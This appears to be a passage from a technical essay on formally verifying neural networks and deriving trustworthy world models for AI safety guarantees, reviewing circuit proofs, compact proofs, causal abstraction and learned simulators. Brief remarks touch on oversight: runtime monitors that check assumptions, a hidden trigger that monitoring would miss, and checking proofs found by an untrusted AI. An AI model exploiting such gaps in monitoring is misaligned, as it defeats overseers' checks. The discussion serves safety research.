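A proof can cover every input in a region, including ones that sampling would almost never find. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, and consider only the top three levels strong enough for a high-assurance guarantee. At level 8, a test must show after a finite time how much possible behaviour it has not yet covered. Level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof that people can read. A statistical certificate doesn't fit neatly into this ranking because it gives a limit after finitely many runs, but only for an average, and the limit itself has a small chance of being wrong.

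Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit behaves like the whole network throughout a region of inputs. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that takes one input and produces both outputs. Existing verification software can then calculate how far apart the two outputs could be for any input in the region. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and try removing one part at a time. They keep a removal only if the software proves that the outputs will stay close.

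The experiments covered four image tasks. Each region consisted of three images and every image that differed from one of them by at most a small amount per pixel. The comparison circuits were found in the ordinary way, by checking only the three images themselves. In the table, a filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image.

| Task | Parts in the network | Ordinary circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, ordinary and proved | Average time to find a proved circuit |
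|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photos | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits held, as their proofs guaranteed. Most of the ordinary circuits matched the network on the three images but failed for some tiny change to those images. Adding about one to three parts to a circuit usually fixed this.

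These proofs set the removed parts to zero. Hadad and colleagues also proved a second property, which allows the removed parts to take any values that inputs in the region could give them. This is closer to what a high-level model needs, because leaving a part out implies that its value doesn't matter. The slowest of these searches took about 90 minutes per circuit. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found in the ordinary way had this second property.

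A search that removes one part at a time can leave unnecessary parts in the circuit. Suppose the output is *u* − *v* + *x*, and *u* and *v* are always equal. Removing either *u* or *v* changes the output, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem if it checks both properties together and lets the removed parts take a wide enough range of values, including any mixture of values from different inputs. Under these conditions, adding a part to a valid circuit never makes it invalid, so a search that removes one part at a time ends with a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed without making it invalid.

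The guarantees are narrower than a claim that the circuit behaves like the network. The proof compares only the circuit's and the network's scores for the correct answer, and in the digit task it allowed these to differ by 2. A change of that size can alter the odds of an answer about sevenfold, so the circuit might output a different digit. The guarantees also covered only very small input regions. When the team let each pixel in the digit images change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so it was hardly simpler than the network.

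Scale is the most serious limit. The digit network has about 10,000 weights, while today's language models have billions. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger networks as verification software improves, but they acknowledge that it can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

An explanation of how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed this on 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer. The transformers read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

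There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove a transformer's exact accuracy by trying all of them. This would be infeasible for a language model, which might have 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of only ten tokens. The team therefore looked for shorter proofs that use the way the transformers work. A transformer gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest number in the input gets most of the attention, and the transformer copies it to the output.

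For example, the team showed that they could verify a long list of inputs by checking only those with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the transformer is right about all the simpler inputs made this way from a more complicated one, it must also be right about the complicated one.

| Type of proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
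|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the transformer's main paths and check only simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

These guarantees cover every possible input, not just small regions around a few examples. Each proof combines a theorem that holds for any weights with a calculation on the weights of one transformer, so a poor explanation lowers the guaranteed accuracy but doesn't make the guarantee false. Among the shortest proofs, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for transformers that followed the explanation more closely.

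The main obstacle was the part of each transformer that the explanation left out. This part looked like noise and had little effect in practice, but the proof had to cover the case where it did as much damage as possible. If 100 random errors of size 1 add up, the total is typically about 10, because most of them cancel, but in the worst case it is 100. Unless we know why the errors cancel, we have to use the worst case, which gets worse each time the errors pass through another calculation. One of the shorter proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

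Gross and colleagues expected this problem in larger networks too, since there may be no short explanation of why the errors cancel. They suggested settling for arguments about typical errors instead of the worst case. Such arguments might give useful estimates for large networks, but without the certainty of a proof.

### Proving that a simpler network is sound

Verification software can contain bugs, so it is safer if a separate program can check the result. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) proposes a two-part proof that such a program could check. The first part shows that a smaller network is a sound abstraction of the original for a given set of inputs. The second shows that the smaller network never produces a forbidden output for those inputs. Together they imply that the original network never produces a forbidden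 output for those inputs either.

The smaller network replaces some of the original's neurons with intervals. Suppose a neuron's value always lies between 0.09 and 0.11 for the inputs we care about, and the next neuron multiplies it by −5. We can delete the first neuron and add the interval [−0.55, −0.45] to the second neuron's weighted sum. For those inputs, the smaller network then outputs a range that always contains the original network's output.

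If this range is too wide, the smaller network may produce a forbidden output that the original never would. The procedure then restores some of the detail and tries again. It produces the two-part proof only after finding a small network that meets the specification, so it avoids spending time on proofs that fail.

The checking program only has to confirm each deletion and each interval, regardless of how the smaller network was found, so it can be slow, simple and very reliable. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can be enough to check a mathematical proof, however hard it was to find. This makes it reasonable to let an untrusted AI search for the proof.

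Elboher and colleagues described their proposal as work in progress, giving a worked example with five hidden neurons and leaving implementation and tests on realistic networks for later. Their method also merges neurons whose values fall in similar ranges, regardless of what the neurons represent, so the smaller network may be no more readable than the original. One could instead start from a readable causal model, add an interval for everything it leaves out, and prove that the result is sound. The experience of Gross and colleagues suggests that in a large network those intervals would quickly become too wide.

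### Errors over many steps

Under the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula for a world model's errors, a 1% chance of error at each step gives about a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right. Raising that chance to 95% requires an error rate of no more than about 0.05% per step, and establishing this rate at 95% confidence takes about 5,840 runs without a failure. Meeting the same targets for a million steps takes about 58 million runs without a failure.

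Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the chance of error at each step is at most 1% regardless of what happened at earlier steps. If we know only that each step is wrong in 1% of runs, every run of 100 steps could contain exactly one error, in which case the chance of a perfect run would be 0.

A statistical certificate for randomly chosen plans gives very little protection when an AI system uses the world model to choose its actions, because the system's choices change which situations occur. Suppose the system compares 1,000 plans, and the model wrongly predicts excellent results for ten of them. A certified error rate of 1% would be correct, but the system picks the plan with the best predicted result, so it will probably pick one of those ten.

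A sound abstraction always includes the true outcome among those it predicts are possible, however many steps we take and however the system chooses its plans. But its predictions can become vaguer with more steps. If the model predicts the change in a tank's water level to within 1 cm per minute, the uncertainty after 100 minutes may be a metre in either direction. The uncertainty doesn't keep growing if the system corrects itself, for example with a valve that returns the water to the same level every few minutes.

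### Will the abstraction hold for the next input?

Suppose a network reads two sensors, each of which gives 0 or 1. It copies the first reading to an internal neuron, copies that neuron's value to the output, and ignores the second sensor. The two sensors agree in every test, so the only inputs tested are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Someone now proposes a high-level model in which the *second* sensor sets the internal variable, which then sets the output. Every interchange intervention on the internal neuron has the predicted effect, and the high-level model matches the network on every tested input. But it identifies the wrong sensor as the cause. On the untested input (1, 0), the network outputs 1, while the high-level model predicts 0.

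No finite set of tests can guarantee how a network behaves on untested inputs. For any network and any list of tested inputs, we can construct another network that behaves identically on the list but adds 1 to its output on some other input. Every claim about untested inputs therefore rests on some assumption, and causal abstraction is no worse off than other methods in this respect. This leaves open which assumptions are reasonable for a trained network.

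A more practical reply is to make the condition part of the high-level model, so that the model applies only when the sensors agree, just as the ideal gas law applies only at low densities. But this corrects only the model's predictions, not its account of which sensor the network uses. The network still gets its answer from the first sensor when the sensors agree, so an engineer who trusted the high-level model would protect the wrong one from tampering. To find out which sensor the network uses, experimenters have to change one sensor at a time, even if the sensors never change separately in normal use.

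A proof over a region helps if the region is large enough. If the region included every pair of readings between 0 and 1, the verifier would find the error at (1, 0). But if it covered only readings within 0.1 of the tested inputs, the two sensors could differ by at most 0.2. A proof that allowed an error of 0.2 would then succeed, even though the high-level model is off by 1 at (1, 0).

If the engineers know the condition, they can also check it while the system is running. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and the car switches to a simpler backup system if they don't. In the sensor example, a monitor would only need to compare the two readings. Monitoring would not help with a condition nobody has thought of, such as a hidden trigger that changes the network's behaviour.

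## Is a model of the network's computation also a model of the world?

Certificates and proofs about a network limit how far a high-level model can differ from that network, but a safety proof needs a limit on how far the model can differ from the system's surroundings. Interchange interventions test only how well the model matches the network. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, between causal structure that a neural network merely induces and the causal structure of whatever the network is about.

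### A heating controller

Suppose a small network controls an electric heater. It reads the outdoor temperature *t* and a dial setting *p* from 0 to 5, and calculates the room temperature as *R* = *t* + 4*p*. If *R* is above 25 degrees, it cuts the power. Our high-level model has the same steps. In this house, raising the dial by 1 warms the room by 4 degrees, so the model correctly describes both the network and the house.

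The owner then insulates the walls, and each step on the dial now warms the room by 6 degrees. The network hasn't changed, so every interchange intervention on *R* still has the predicted effect. We can prove from the high-level model that the heater never takes the room above 25 degrees. The proof is valid, but on a 10-degree day with the dial at 3, the network calculates 22 degrees and leaves the power on, and the room reaches 28.

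A formula can also describe the world without describing the network's computation. Suppose we keep the original house but replace the network with a timer that cuts the power at ten every evening. The formula *R* = *t* + 4*p* still describes the house, but nothing in the timer carries *R*, so no swap could confirm that the timer computes it. We could still use the formula to prove things about the house. A safety proof therefore needs the claim about the environment, and the claim about the network is useful only as a way to arrive at it.

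If the high-level model's value of *R* is always within α degrees of the network's, and the network's value is always within β degrees of the real temperature, then the high-level model's value is always within α + β degrees of the real temperature. We can find α by studying the network, but to find β we also have to measure the temperature of the room.

Even a small α + β doesn't cover everything people might do in the house. If we force *R* to 30 inside the network, the network cuts the power. If someone lights a fire and the room reaches 30 degrees, the heater stays on because the network has no thermometer. The arrow from *R* to the power switch is therefore correct only if *R* means an activation, not the temperature of the room.

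### Which actions count as interventions?

Interventions are operations in a model, while people act on real things. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, add the missing link, which they call an interpretation. It is a rule that determines which real actions count as which interventions. A causal model is interventionally valid under an interpretation if, whenever an action *a* counts as an intervention *d*,

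(what we observe after *a*) = (what the model predicts after *d*)

Both sides are probability distributions over the quantities in the model.

Jørgensen and colleagues show that it is circular to count an action as an intervention on *B* only if it changes *B* as intended and leaves the rest of the model's mechanisms alone. In their example, Sofia believes that *A* causes *B* and asks Omar to set *B* to 5. When his results contradict her prediction, she says he must have changed *A* too, and she accepts his experiment only once the results match. Under this rule, every model that fits the passive observations is interventionally valid, so no experiment can refute it.

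The circularity is hard to avoid. They prove that a rule is circular, for every action that changes the observed distribution, if it meets these four requirements:

- An action that produces exactly what the model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- One action never counts as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions we are considering.
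- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables doesn't count as an intervention.

Each sounds reasonable, but we have to give one up. For example, we could accept only interventions that cut a variable off from its usual causes. We could also rank actions by complexity and accept only the simplest one that produces the intended change, which would rule out a smoking experiment whose participants also took up exercise.

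Their cholesterol example shows why this matters for high-level variables. Suppose one unit of LDL cholesterol raises a heart-disease score by 2, and one unit of HDL lowers it by 1. Someone who measures only total cholesterol finds that the score rises by 0.5 per unit on average, and builds a model in which the total causes the score. The model predicts a rise of 0.5 whether a treatment adds one unit of LDL or one unit of HDL, and is wrong in both cases. It fits the observational data, but raising total cholesterol by one unit has no single effect, because the effect depends on how much of the increase is LDL and how much is HDL.

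Jørgensen and colleagues argue that causal abstraction needs an interpretation too, because otherwise it rests on an infinite regress. We justify the high-level model by comparing it with a more detailed causal model, which needs its own justification. For a neural network, the regress ends quickly, because overwriting a stored number is an unambiguous action. There is no such action for a house or a patient, so if we use a model extracted from a network as a world model, we have to list the real actions it covers. For the heater, the list would include turning the dial but not lighting a fire.

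### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Some networks must contain information about their environment, because they could not act competently without it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a precise version of this under these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always observes the current one.
- The agent has at least two actions, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
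- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent accepts goals that consist of up to *n* sub-goals in order. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

The agent's choices then determine an estimate of every transition probability in the environment. If *P* is the true probability of a transition and *P̂* is the estimate,

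|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimates come from either-or goals. Suppose a robot presses a button that sometimes opens a door. We let it choose between two goals, "the door opens at most *k* times in 100 presses" and "the door opens more than *k* times", and its first move shows which it chose. A competent robot chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. If its choice switches when *k* reaches about 70, we can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time, without looking at the robot's weights or watching the door.

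With δ = 0.1 and *n* = 50, the error is at most 0.11 for a transition with a probability of 0.5. For rare events, the bound is much looser relative to the probability. If an accident has a true probability of 0.001, the error can be 0.0067, so the recovered model might give it a probability of zero. Getting within 10% of the true value would take goals with about 220,000 sub-goals, although the error shrinks faster for nearly perfect agents. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn low-probability transitions, which are often the ones a safety proof is about.

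An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain a world model. Even if it is optimal, its choices provably carry no information about the transition probabilities.

They tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length they tried, the agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agent learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment has only 2,000 transition probabilities. A system described by 100 yes-or-no variables has far too many states to query an agent about each one or to read the resulting table.

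Access to the network's internals could help with this. A high-level causal model might describe such a system with a few dozen rules about named variables. Internals might also reveal information that behaviour doesn't. For example, an agent might represent its environment correctly but plan badly, and Richens and colleagues expect that probes could then succeed where their algorithm fails. Their theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan, but interventions on the activations could test whether it does.

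The behavioural algorithm, however, needs only the agent's choices and a list of states and actions, so it has no alignment map that could supply the world model.

The agent's competence connects the recovered model to the real environment. If we assume only that the agent does well according to its own model of the environment, the same algorithm returns that model, including its mistakes. To check whether the agent is competent, we have to watch it act in the world or compare it with a model of the world we already trust.

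### Networks that learn a known hidden process

Researchers can study both claims at once if they build the environment themselves. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states. At each step, the process produces one of six symbols, with probabilities that depend on its hidden state, and then moves to another state at random. In the easy version, a state's typical symbol usually identifies it. In the hard version, the states produce such similar mixtures of symbols that even an ideal observer could identify the current state only 38% of the time. All the networks predicted the next symbol almost as well as the best possible predictor.

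X sorted each network's activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states, and measured how often the network moved from one cluster to another. If the network tracks the process as a four-state machine, these frequencies should match the true transition probabilities. The table gives the average difference between the two, where 0 is a perfect match. These revised results replace those of a first version from May 2026.

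| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

In the easy version, clustering recovers the process quite well, but it does so almost as well from an untrained network. The symbols reveal so much about the hidden states that even random weights group the activations usefully. The extracted model describes the environment, but this is not evidence that the network learned that model in training. Training makes a clear difference only in the medium version.

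Swaps show a similar decline. Copying in activations from a different cluster changed the trained network's predictions more than copying them from the same cluster did, by 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium version and 0.002 in the hard version.

In the hard version, the four-state machine describes the environment exactly, because X built the environment that way, but it describes the network poorly. The networks still predicted well, so their failure to form four clusters doesn't mean they had learned the wrong process. An observer who can't tell which state the process is in should track the probability of each state, and these probabilities vary smoothly instead of falling into four groups. The same is probably true of networks that get data from only part of a hospital or a power grid. Their variables may correspond to estimates of the world's variables instead of the variables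 themselves.

The extraction method also had an advantage in this test that it would not have in an unfamiliar environment. It received the correct number of states and used the true states to label the clusters.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

Good predictions are weak evidence that a network has learned how its environment works. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

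They then tested what the network had learned by giving it small amounts of data on new tasks and observing how it generalised. A network organised around Newtonian mechanics should easily learn quantities that depend on masses, relative positions and velocities. This one generalised poorly, often giving similar answers for planets in very different situations and different answers for planets in similar ones.

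The team also trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance. The search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

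Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar gap. When the team retrained one to reconstruct the board from the moves so far, it often got the pieces wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting legal moves doesn't require knowing every piece, but a board with wrong pieces can't reliably show who is winning.

These tests measure what a network learns easily after further training, which isn't quite the same as what it computes when it predicts an orbit. Failing to find Newton's laws also doesn't show that the network had no model of orbits, since Kepler predicted orbits accurately with ellipses before anyone knew about gravitational force.

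Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, followed this up. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it managed this only partly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see:

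| Positions the network sees | How well probes find the force (R²) | How well probes find the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| The last 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| The last 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The team calls the network with 2 positions Newtonian and the network with 100 Keplerian. The evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't show that the networks use the force or the ellipse. Part of the Newtonian result may be unavoidable. Over a short time step, the next position is roughly twice the current position, minus the previous one, plus a term proportional to the force. A probe that can read all three positions can therefore get the force by subtraction.

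The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately because fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out the noise, so anyone choosing a simulator by its accuracy would pick it. But it would probably be a worse world model for someone deciding whether to use a spacecraft to push an asteroid onto a new orbit. After the push, a network that uses only the last two positions could follow the new orbit almost immediately, while the Keplerian network would probably mix points from the old orbit with points from the new one.

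The orbit results don't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which concerns agents that can achieve many different goals by acting. The orbit networks were trained only on observations, so nothing in their training depended on the effects of interventions. A network trained to act, or trained on the results of many different actions, therefore seems more promising for extracting a world model than one trained only to predict.

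### Do we need the network at all?

Anyone who has a high-level model to test on a network could test it directly against the world instead. The owner of the heater can check *R* = *t* + 4*p* on the house itself with a thermometer in an afternoon. Studying the network takes more work and leaves β unknown. On this view, causal abstraction is useful for understanding networks but redundant as a source of world models.

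One reply is that a network may contain knowledge that nobody has written down. AI systems already make accurate predictions in fields where people have no good model, such as parts of biology. However, *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes mixed results from attempts to extract scientific knowledge from such systems. In models trained on proteins, researchers have found features for binding sites and structural motifs, which biologists already knew about. In models trained on single cells, they found circuits that reflect which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. Those models also predict the effects of altering genes no better than simpler methods do.

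Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability is about interpreting the model, not the world, and that researchers should train networks to organise what they learn around reusable mechanisms. That is reasonable advice for new networks, but existing ones may still contain something new, because researchers find it much easier to recognise a feature that already has a name. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work, since researchers must already have thought of force to benefit from a probe for it.

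The reply is stronger when people know the variables but not the numbers. Someone who knows that the room temperature depends on the weather and the dial, but not by how much, could read the 4 in *R* = *t* + 4*p* from the network. The algorithm of Richens and colleagues does this on a larger scale by turning a list of states and actions into 2,000 estimated probabilities. We would still have to check these numbers against the world, but checking a number usually takes fewer measurements than finding it.

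Another reply is that we can run a network on any input, including situations we can't test in the world, such as a reactor meltdown or the release of a virus. But if the network and the high-level model agree about an untested situation, that shows only that they make the same prediction. The network has no data from that situation either, and the five nonsensical laws of gravity show that a network can generalise very badly even when it has predicted its training task almost perfectly.

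Evidence about a network's internals can still affect how much we trust its extrapolations. Suppose swaps show that the heating network uses the same formula at every temperature from −5 to 20 degrees, and would also use it at −15. If the formula has been accurate from −5 to 20, we have some reason to expect a good prediction at −15, and a stronger reason than if the network stored a separate answer for each temperature. The prediction could still be wrong, because the heater might trip a fuse at −15, and the network has no data about fuses.

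Evidence against the network is more useful. If swaps show that the network switches to an unrelated shortcut below −5 degrees, we have a good reason not to rely on it there, and we don't have to wait for a cold night to find out. So I think the objection is right wherever people can write a good model and measure the world. Elsewhere, studying the network can suggest numbers and reveal untrustworthy predictions, but it can't replace measurements.

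### Training a world model for the verifier

People who want a learned world model can also train one directly, instead of extracting it from a network trained for something else. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this for systems that steer or brake using a camera. The camera is the hard part of the environment to model, because no simple equation gives the image it will record.

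Their world model is a small network that generates the image. Its inputs are the vehicle's state, such as its distance from an obstacle, and a few numbers that represent physical conditions such as lighting. A range of values for these numbers therefore corresponds to a range of real conditions. The designers built the network from operations that verification software can handle, and wrote the equations for the vehicle's motion by hand.

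They tried this on two tasks. For the task of taxiing an aircraft along a runway, they tested only how closely the generated images matched images held back from training. The best version scored 0.904 on a measure of structural similarity (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.855 for an older image generator with about 12 times as many parameters. They didn't repeat the safety verification that earlier researchers had done for this task.

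The other task was emergency braking, where a car has to stop before it reaches an obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to prove that the car stops safely from every point in each cell, for every image the world model could produce.

| World model | Cells proved safe | Cells with a confirmed failure | Unresolved cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
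| Earlier greyscale image generator | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| New colour world model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

An earlier method had left 38% of the greyscale cells unresolved. Nearly all of the unresolved colour cells are ones that Akinwande and colleagues have not analysed yet. The controller doesn't cause most of the failures. At full braking, the car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so in almost a third of the starting conditions it can't stop in time whatever the controller does.

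These proofs about a learned world model are sound, and they did not require extracting a high-level model from the image generator. The verifier can work with variables that people don't understand, as long as it can bound the operations on them. Readability matters when people have to judge whether the world model is right, and here they can inspect the inputs but not the intermediate steps. The image generator is therefore still close to a trained black-box simulator in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking.

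Akinwande and colleagues say that their guarantees hold for the world model and that nothing formal connects it to a real camera. They trained and tested it only on simulated images. The colour version scored 0.823 for structural similarity, well above the earlier colour generator's 0.489, but the score is an average, so a rare kind of glare could fool the braking system without affecting the score much. They also verified the colour system with a simpler image-reading network than the original benchmark's, because the verifier is much slower on the original.

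A world model trained directly has to match only the environment, so its error is β. An extracted model also has to match the network it came from, which adds the error α. Extraction is worth this extra error if the network has learned from much more experience than anyone could collect for a purpose-built model, or if people need to understand the result. Engineers can record as many images as they need from a camera on a car, so training the world model directly is better in that case.
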